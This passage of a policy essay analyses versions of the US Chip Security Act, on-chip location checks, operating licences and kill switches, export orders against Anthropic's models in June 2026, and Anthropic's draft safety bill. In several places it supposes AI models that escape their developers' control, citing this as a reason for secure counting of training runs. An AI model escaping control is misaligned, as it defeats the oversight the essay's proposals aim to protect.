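| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them |
| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clause on hardware for location checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clause on chips in the United States | No | No | Yes |

The most important change was probably to let companies comply without any feature on the chip. The July draft listed site audits, certifications by American companies and pings as alternatives, along with any other method that Commerce found convincing. Huizenga's amendment keeps this list, with small changes. In the amendment, an attestation is a company's own statement that it can account for all its chips, not a chip's cryptographic signature. Commerce could accept one from an American company, its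 subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable. An American company or subsidiary making the statement would have to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

Commerce could also set different rules for different regions and companies. It might require pings from a small neocloud in Malaysia but accept a signed statement from an American cloud company nearby. The American subsidiary in the earlier example, which broke a treaty by training an oversized model in an approved Malaysian data centre, might then comply with Commerce's rules without any check on its chips.

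This flexibility has merits for catching smugglers. A large American cloud company is unlikely to smuggle chips, and an auditor can inspect uninstalled chips, which would not answer a ping. But Rehman points out that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who can predict when the auditors will come has time to hide what they are looking for, which is why nuclear inspectors may arrive at short notice. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the objection is good. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, inspectors found replicas where the servers should have been.

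### Slower and more optional

If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the May 2025 text would give Commerce until the end of June 2027 to require location verification and until the end of 2027 to finish studying further mechanisms. Any mechanisms it chose would be compulsory on exports by the end of 2029.

Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would report to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. It would have until the end of 2028 to complete its first study of improvements, and could then require them by the end of 2030.

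The extra six months before the first requirement matter for export enforcement. If smuggling continued at the average rate implied by the estimate for 2024 and 2025, about 114,000 chips would be moved in that time, more than the 29-day training run needs. The later dates matter more to people worried about dangerous AI. Rehman complains that some deadlines in the March version are longer than Rehman expects AI to take to transform the world. Anthropic expects that transformation by 2028, in which case even an eager Commerce Department might still be studying improvements when they were most needed. The deadlines are maximums, however, and Rehman wants campaigners to press the department to move much faster.

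Replacing "shall" with "may" does less harm than it appears to. The original text required Commerce to mandate further mechanisms only if it judged them appropriate, so an unwilling Secretary could have judged that they were not. But the change does remove the obligation to act on a favourable finding. Commerce could now agree with its own experts that a better mechanism is appropriate and still not require it.

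Dropping the workload study is a bigger loss for safety. The study would have required the American government to examine the feasibility, reliability and cost of workload verification, and to estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat it on a large scale. A treaty negotiator would want this information, though it is hardly needed to enforce export controls. The study would not have put workload verification on any chip, and whatever followed would have covered only exports.

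### What the limiting clauses do

The main provisions of Huizenga's amendment end with limits on what Commerce must require. Commerce does not have to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area). It also does not have to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or apply any of the requirements to chips in the United States. The mandate excludes chips that were neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, and manufacturers such as TSMC unless they also design the chips.

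Every version of the bill applied only to chips exported or transferred abroad, so the clause on American chips did not narrow the bill but only makes this limit explicit. The bill's export-control purpose set that limit before negotiations began. As a result, most of the largest known clusters fall outside the Act.

These clauses do not direct officials to require a kill switch, but they do not forbid one either, and the amendment leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact. A future Secretary could try to use those powers to require a shut-off on exported chips. The Act itself might even allow this, because permission to require "additional mechanisms" is not a direction to require them, though a court could well read the clause more strictly. The clause should therefore not greatly reassure foreign buyers who fear an American off-switch, since it shows what Congress wants now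 but does not bind future Secretaries.

The clause on hardware covers only location verification, which mostly doesn't need new hardware. A device such as FlexHEG falls outside the clause, but the amendment does nothing to advance the development of such a device, because its studies concern diversion and the security of exported chips.

### Selling chips as well as withholding them

The aim of stopping smuggling cannot explain why the House added the clause on kill switches. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that lock themselves in China, which would make them worth very little to a smuggler. The original bill required Commerce to study that sort of mechanism, and if the House had only wanted to keep chips from China, it would have had good reason to retain the requirement.

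The better explanation is that the bill's sponsors also want everyone else to keep buying American chips. A foreign government might tolerate a location check but refuse to build its data centres on chips that Washington could turn off, and Nvidia has argued publicly against kill switches. This commercial aim was present from the start, in the statement about American technology as the foundation of the world's AI, and became more prominent with each version. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would recommend mechanisms that are cost-effective and ensure American technological leadership. All three texts also allow for the possibility of looser export rules for chips with the required mechanisms, much like the bargain Burga proposed.

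The waiver shows the same priority. Under the amendment, Commerce could suspend any of the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national-security interests, and that its other powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips that the Act did not cover. The last condition would be difficult to meet today because Huawei's output is so small. But the waiver would let Commerce respond to the spread of uncovered foreign chips by exempting American ones, whereas a safety regulator would try to bring the foreign chips under the rules.

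A provision in the July draft was closer to the regulator's response. It authorised Commerce to apply American rules to foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, and allowed a waiver only after that had failed. Huizenga's version refers more generally to the department's existing powers.

Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, and the industry had an obvious interest in most of the other changes too, but the drafts do not record who asked for what.

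### Into the defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures like to attach them to it. In July 2026 there was a move to add three China-related export-control measures to the bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, the chip measures were still only candidates for inclusion in the Senate's bill.

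Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Bloomberg reported that they could release the whole package within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had not previously signalled his support.

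The package's exact wording will remain uncertain until the leaders release it. Huizenga's amendment is the most detailed guide to what House sponsors wanted in June, but it may not have been adopted, and the negotiators may have changed it. The reported summary suggests that the package is closer to the later versions than to the original. According to Faisal, Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips shipped abroad, a choice that Cotton's 2025 text did not offer.

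As reported, the Chip Security Act and the other two measures all concern who gets chips or the means to make them, and none limits what an approved owner may train. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

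### The coalition

Scott gave his reasons when he opened a hearing on the same day. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), he told the senators that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner and that he wanted it to be the United States, to preserve the country's "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". Critics say that chip controls are about American dominance, and Scott stated that aim openly.

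Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills and also wants to rein in AI development at home, but she kept the two causes apart in her opening statement. She argued that, whatever people think of regulating AI in general, nobody wants the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. She summarized the Act by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

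That is an effective way to build a majority, because supporters don't have to agree on whether AI is dangerous. Scott, who sees the Act as a way to win the race, can vote for it alongside Warren, who hopes to slow the race down. But it means nobody in the coalition has to accept a limit on American training runs in return for the other side's vote. Warren promised to fight for AI regulation separately, in the next Congress.

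Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House science committee, is a cosponsor and has worked on the technical details. Some organisations concerned with AI risk also support location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has pointed to Nvidia chips in Chinese military systems, an argument Cotton or Scott could also have made. The group may well believe it, but when safety campaigners talk about smuggling and the Chinese army, legislators have little reason to write a bill about anything else.

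The bill's prospects improved in November for reasons unrelated to AI safety. News reports revealed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. American officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, though he says he does not believe she had any. Lawmakers and advocates expected the news to make chip legislation more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Within days, the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)).

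### What the industry said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

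Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass, the company never put anything in writing, and it did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. However, the demonstration on the H100 and Nvidia's own location feature support his account. The association's objection was reasonable if it meant that nobody had tested the method across hundreds of thousands of chips under attack by smugglers, but it now looks wrong if it meant that chipmakers might be unable to make the method work at all. The objection was also a weak argument against audits, which the House draft had allowed as an alternative since the previous July.

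The industry probably had commercial concerns as well as doubts about feasibility. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to sell more chips to China. The campaign was about sales rather than tracking, but a company that wants to sell to China also has an interest in weak enforcement. Tiahrt (2026) made the commercial case openly in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urging Congress to leave such additions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

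By the end of November, Nvidia had changed its public position and said it would support efforts by Congress to set limits on chip transfers (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress*). At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks, the Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his, the Gain AI Act, and was now claiming to be in favour.

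Huang's testimony on 3 December removed one of the remaining arguments against the Act. He had previously maintained that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion to China, but he told Scott that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and cited Fleet Intelligence as a safeguard. He also stressed that the supply chain is complicated because Nvidia sells to computer makers, who assemble the machines (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

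These statements are compatible, since smuggling can be common without Nvidia knowing who is responsible. Huang still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's direct customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. But a supplier's confidence in its direct customers proves little if it cannot tell who is smuggling, which is the best argument for a legal requirement.

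Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after visiting its data centres. Huang said Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but he testified that he did not believe the company had diverted chips. The visits had raised a suspicion that Nvidia could not resolve. Pings would not have helped if the boxes held uninstalled chips, but a government auditor with a right to open them might have. A strong version of the Act would therefore require both pings and government audits for risky buyers. Huizenga's text allows Commerce to combine them but does not require it to.

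The hearings may have contributed to Nvidia's change of position, but the Act has also become easier for the company to accept. The later versions do not direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks or a shut-off, and Nvidia already offers software that could meet part of the requirement.

### What safety advocates gained

The provision most useful for a future treaty has hardly changed since May 2025. It lets Commerce verify who owns exported chips and where they are, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Huizenga's version lets Commerce demand the necessary information from almost anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or shipping the chips. Several years of such records would help governments that later wanted a census of AI chips, particularly for chips that had changed hands.

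The power is optional, though, so Commerce would have to choose to obtain the records and then keep them after they had served their original purpose. An export official can reasonably delete the file on an old chip that no longer needs a licence, but a treaty inspector would want to keep it because a large stock of old chips could still train a dangerous model. Preserving records would cost little, and safety advocates could ask for it without seeking changes to the bill.

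Under the amendment, Commerce must consult the public and experts, including specialists in advanced AI and people from universities and research organisations. Advocates could use this consultation to press for inspections at short notice, and for pings with openly documented cryptography instead of company statements. Both measures would help against smugglers, so advocates could argue for them without changing the Act's purpose.

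Workload verification would be much harder to restore. Commerce must still study any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of exported chips, which could in principle include checks on what the chips compute. But a use is unauthorized only if a rule forbids it. As long as American export law does not limit the size of an approved owner's training runs, there would be no rule to enforce by measuring them. Advocates would first need a law or treaty that limits training, and the Chip Security Act does not make one more likely.

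So far, safety advocates appear to have helped build a better export-control system, with a registry that may be useful to them later. Their support was probably not decisive, since Scott and Warren reached agreement without any appeal to AI safety, and the revelations about Nvidia did more to advance the bill in November. The bill was still a poor result for safety advocates if they expected it to lay a foundation for checking training runs, because the House removed the workload study, the only part that moved toward such checks.

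## Whether the rules would bind American developers

A safety rule has to apply to whoever is most likely to build a dangerous system first, which at present is probably an American company training a model on chips in the United States. The Chip Security Act would impose no requirements on chips that stay in the country, and Nvidia requires only foreign neoclouds to use its tracking tool. Even if both measures stopped all smuggling, an American developer could still train a model of any size without any mechanism on its chips to check or stop the run.

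### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. All five belong to American companies. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
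|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceXAI |

These figures are rough, and the one for Google DeepMind could be off by more than half a million in either direction. But the 100,000 chips in the 29-day training run described earlier would have been only about 6 per cent of what OpenAI was using.

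Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies also build data centres abroad, and Epoch does not track where each owner keeps its chips, so the figures do not show how much of this compute is in the United States.

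Epoch AI's lists of individual sites are better evidence of location. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Another Epoch page ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. The gap between the two Colossus 2 figures is unsurprising, since Epoch expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. The leading sites on both lists are American, and so are the five largest that Epoch expects companies to complete in 2027 and 2028.

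Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s. If all of it were used for one training run, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed in the earlier example, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations in about two days. In practice, a site of this size runs many jobs at once, and coordinating so many chips would probably reduce efficiency somewhat. Still, a safety regime that left out this one building would miss more computing power than smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years.

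### Where export law stops

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American export-control statute, mostly covers goods, software and technology that leave the United States, move between foreign countries or are transferred within one. It also covers "deemed exports", when someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Selling a chip to a data centre in Texas is none of these, so BIS cannot make a location check or an operating licence a condition of the sale.

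American AI companies employ many foreign engineers, and the deemed export rules cover the technical knowledge those engineers receive. But the rules give BIS no obvious power over how many computing operations the companies run.

A domestic chip rule would therefore need another legal basis, possibly the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the president could use the act to compel companies to accept government contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government claimed most of the available computing power for its own project, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. The Biden administration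 used the act much more modestly, for its since-revoked order on reporting large training runs.

A new statute would be slower but much safer. Congress can regulate chips sold or used in the United States, and it could say which runs need permission, who gives it and how a company can appeal. An act of Congress would also be harder for a new president to cancel.

### Binding developers through their chips

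The most direct approach is to license frontier training and have a domestic regulator renew the chips' operating licences only for approved runs. The CNAS design would allow this.

The rules would be harder to apply when a developer rents its chips. When Anthropic trains a model at New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and would presumably apply for the keys, but only Anthropic can say what the run is for and how large it will be. Putting all the duties on the owner would make Amazon responsible for another company's model, while putting them all on the developer would leave the regulator with no control over the chips. The owner and the developer would both need duties, and someone would have to add up the operations when a developer such as OpenAI uses several suppliers.

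Putting the feature into every data-centre AI chip, whoever makes it, would avoid having to guess in advance which chips will be used in a dangerous run. A rule designed around Nvidia's exports would miss much of the hardware available to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because Google uses its own processors, called TPUs, and Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips.

New chips would soon outnumber old ones. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If every chip it added in 2025 had carried a governance feature, the feature would have covered more than three-quarters of its compute by December. The older chips could still have handled almost four of the 29-day runs at once, so even if every new chip had the feature, older ones would need some other arrangement, such as inspections or added devices.

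The government could also limit its own purchases of AI services to data centres with the required features. This would need less new law, but it probably gives the government too little leverage. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion this year, and companies that spend so much could keep separate, compliant sites for their government work. Officials can also use purchasing power to punish a company. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

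Faster permitting may be a better inducement, because every large data centre needs permits. Arnab Datta and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress have proposed relaxing federal permitting for large clusters that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. Secure counting of training operations could be another condition. This would resemble Burga's bargain for foreign buyers, except that the reward would be quicker construction instead of a larger import allowance.

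### The case for symmetry

A model that escapes its developer's control is as dangerous in a Tennessee data centre as in a Malaysian one. If a chip feature is meant to prevent such escapes, there is no safety reason to require it only in Malaysia, especially since the larger clusters are in places like Tennessee.

Applying the rules to American companies too might also improve them. Officials who can monitor only foreigners have little reason to limit what the monitoring reveals. American companies have lobbyists, allies in Congress and constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, which foreign owners abroad generally lack. A monitoring feature that had to satisfy these companies would probably disclose less and come with a proper appeals process.

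The usual objection is that the United States should not restrain its own developers while China's go unrestrained. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already makes companies pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This shows that China regulates AI, but not that it restrains training, since the assessment is a requirement for public release.

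A better argument for export-only rules is that the government doesn't need controls built into chips to regulate a company it can take to court. An American developer has offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of a judge, and officials can demand its records or send inspectors. American courts and officials have no such power over whoever holds a chip that has disappeared into Shanghai. It is therefore reasonable to want a shut-off mechanism on exported chips but not on chips in Texas.

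But the argument assumes a domestic law for the judge to enforce, and no federal law currently limits the size of a training run. Even with such a law, a court would need evidence, and without chip features regulators would have to rely largely on the developer's account. In the United States, these features are therefore most useful for verification. Courts can handle most enforcement, except where a run could cause harm before a judge could act.

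### Ball's objection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the strongest case against on-chip monitoring in the United States. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, accepts that chips are easier to regulate than software. He even sees an advantage in having chips check for malicious uses of AI, because this would relieve developers of open-weight models of a monitoring duty they cannot perform.

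Ball thinks the drawbacks would be far too great. At best, he says, the mechanism would be a "government-mandated security vulnerability" in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst a back door that let the government watch all the computing done on it. He cites as a precedent the law that requires American telephone companies to build in access for police wiretaps. Chinese hackers broke into those companies' networks partly through that access. Ball also expects monitoring to drive AI use into an underground market, since people can already run capable models on their own computers. He thinks it would give rival countries another reason to develop their own chips.

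The designers of privacy-preserving mechanisms have a good answer to the fear of surveillance. A chip must examine what the user is doing to recognise a malicious use, but it can count the operations in a training run without doing so. A FlexHEG receipt, a hash from Shavit's scheme or an operating licence that measures only running time would not give an official the equivalent of a wiretap. Recomputation exposes the developer's data and code, but only to the secured machines that Baker and colleagues call for.

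They have a weaker answer to the fear of sabotage. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anybody, and an attacker who stopped the regulator from issuing licences could do more harm. If licences lasted one day, a longer failure of the regulator's servers would shut down every data centre under the rule, including those that run AI services for hospitals and banks. Splitting the key among several offices makes theft harder, and licences that last three months leave time for repairs, but long licences do little to stop a run that takes two days. Mechanisms that only verify avoid the risk of a shutdown, because the chips keep running if a counter fails.

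The underground market Ball describes could plausibly serve people who want to run a finished model in private. It is much less plausible for frontier training, which would need a secret site with tens of thousands of chips and an American company willing to risk prosecution.

He proposes instead that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would avoid a mandatory device, but a developer willing to risk such lawsuits could train whatever it liked.

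### Eighteen days in June

Washington used export law to restrict two American models in 2026. On 12 June, BIS told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

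Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some models' weights in 2025, but BIS never enforced it.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis at first, as Just Security noted. The letter to Anthropic rested on two powers, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The 2018 act authorises temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and BIS's regulations let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. It is doubtful that either power covers a chatbot. BIS itself has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might qualify as controlled technology if they contained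 what somebody needed to build a restricted item, but the letter named the models rather than their answers.

Commerce first eased the order for Mythos 5 to allow access for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the terms quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this followed a review conducted with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

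The order affected an American developer more than any chip rule has, but it was badly suited to safety. If somebody could trick Mythos 5 into helping with a cyberattack, an American criminal could do it as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving every American user. The order also restricted access to finished models without limiting the training of new ones.

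The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to Washington. The advertising may have been, but the company must have finished the model earlier. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks that the danger was exaggerated, and that the ban did nothing about the flawed software that makes hacking easy and taught foreign customers that American suppliers are unreliable. His last point is convincing, but the abilities Mythos Preview had already demonstrated make it hard to accept his view that the danger from AI is imaginary.

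CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* is more sympathetic to the officials. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, recalls that strict controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged foreign alternatives, while loose ones let rivals obtain the technology. He sees no clear solution. But when a danger also exists at home, officials have an option Reinsch does not discuss, a domestic safety law that applies to every user.

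### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for such a law, which would give governments the authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic (2026) adds that a threshold based on capabilities may later make more sense.

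In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how the government would block a model's release or use:

1. The Commerce Department identifies a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
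2. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
3. Commerce petitions a federal court and makes the case itself. No other agency or official may suspend the model.
4. The court decides.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who examine the model. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

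Anthropic had lost its two best products overnight in June, on doubtful legal grounds, so it had good reason to want officials to prove their case to a judge first. But the draft also requires that the danger be imminent, which could prevent officials from acting while there was still time. Without that requirement, a court could still hear evidence within days and weigh both kinds of harm.

Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Its duties, including independent audits and incident reports, would depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both this bill and Anthropic's draft call for outside evaluators and would override some state laws on frontier AI. Under Anthropic's draft, however, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could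 never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Ball's scheme also relies on competing private bodies, but the government would authorise and supervise them.

Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model, and AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also said the draft left out some things the company wants, partly because ideas such as its chief executive's proposal for pacing frontier development were too new to put into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

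Both bills rely on auditors, reports and courts, and neither depends on features in chips. That is sensible for most purposes, but it leaves a gap during training. A power to block a model's release comes too late if the model escapes or somebody steals its weights before training ends, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns of both. With a secure count of operations, a regulator would learn that an unusually large training run was under way in time to stop it.

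### Switching the features on at home

People who support security features on exported chips for safety reasons may hope that the same features will later spread to American data centres. They have some grounds for this, because a second version of a chip costs money to design and test, and the maker cannot easily move unsold stock from one market to the other. Nvidia has made special chips for China when the sales justified it, but it would probably prefer to put the same security circuits into everything else it sells. Many chips in the United States could then contain a feature that Congress had required only for exports to countries such as Malaysia.

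| Feature | What American chips have now | Change in law | Change in keys or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nvidia's two newest generations can sign the necessary statements | A duty to report from domestic sites | A registry that includes domestic chips |
| Operating licence in firmware | Nothing in use | A licensing law with a right of appeal | An update containing the regulator's public key, and a bar on older firmware |
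| Operating licence wired into the chip | Nothing in use | The same | New chips, with the right public key built in |
| Secure count of training operations | Counters for debugging, on the H100 | A limit on training, or a duty to report it | Protected counters or added devices |

The location check would be the easiest to extend to American developers, but it would be the least useful because the location of a data center like Colossus 2 is already public. The count would be the most useful, but export enforcement gives manufacturers no reason to build it.

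Whether an operating licence could later bind American buyers depends largely on how the manufacturer disables the lock for them. If it permanently burns out the circuit before delivery, nobody can restore the lock. It could instead ship each chip with an allowance too large to run out in practice. In Petrie's firmware design, about 3 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles would last five years at two billion cycles a second. A regulator could not take back those cycles, because the design restricts a chip by withholding renewals. The manufacturer could also leave the lock out of the domestic firmware and add it by update if the law changes, but the owners would have to install the update, and a company that objected to the law would have little reason to do so quickly.

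Safety advocates who want the option should therefore ask for it now, for example by having manufacturers give American chips one-year licences that renew automatically until Congress decides otherwise. The companies would object, with some justification, that this puts an off-switch in their data centres before any law defines its purpose.

The keys might be less of an obstacle to domestic regulation than to a treaty. If the chips already carried the Commerce Department's public key, a domestic safety regulator could be part of Commerce, and only the law would have to change. CAISI already belongs to the department, and Anthropic's draft would have Commerce petition the court.

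That convenience is also a danger, because the department that cut off two models in June would be able to shut off chips across the whole industry. A company can challenge an order in court before it complies, but an expired licence would stop its chips whether or not it complied. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a second signature from an office outside Commerce and by making renewal automatic unless a judge had ordered otherwise. Manufacturers would have to build the second key into the chips from the start, and a designer concerned only with smuggling would have no reason to include it.

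## What would make rival states accept the mechanisms

Congress can make American companies accept a chip feature they dislike, but China would have to accept it voluntarily, and a treaty that limited training on both sides would need China's agreement. The best evidence of how Beijing might react comes from a dispute in the summer of 2025 over the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers.

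### The H20 dispute

The Trump administration had called sales of Nvidia's H20 chip a "loophole", but it allowed them in July 2025 after intense personal lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to CPO Magazine. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that by the end of the month China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was investigating whether the chip could report its location or be turned off remotely. Regulators summoned Nvidia's executives, and the company soon published a denial in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

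Nobody appears to have published evidence that the H20 had either function. The episode shows only that Chinese officials suspected it did, or found it useful to say so. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Senator Cotton's bill, then before Congress, would have required location checks on exported chips and a study of ways to alter the ones that smugglers obtained. Even if the H20 had no shut-off, the bill gave officials reason to worry about the next chip. Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because outsiders cannot check its secret designs.

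Chinese officials later stopped local technology companies from buying Nvidia products. Suspicion of hidden functions may have been one reason, but Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed that policy for a "paucity of orders" for the stronger H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The sales record does not show how much each motive reduced Nvidia's sales. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter of 2026, so the fear of a back door evidently did not deter every buyer.

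### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hard-wired shut-off is a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile states would try to capture. Nvidia's processors run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. The company says good security uses several layers of protection so that no one flaw can disable the whole system, and a kill switch would deliberately add such a flaw. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, in which security researchers found weaknesses that could have let outsiders tamper with the system. It also compares a kill switch to a remote control for the parking brake that a car dealer keeps after selling the car.

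Nvidia has an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers, but its argument against a secret shut-off with one keyholder is sound. The argument is weaker against an open design with several keyholders, and weakest against a feature that only reports information. The hospital scanner example does not apply to most of the proposals described here, which cover only data-centre AI chips.

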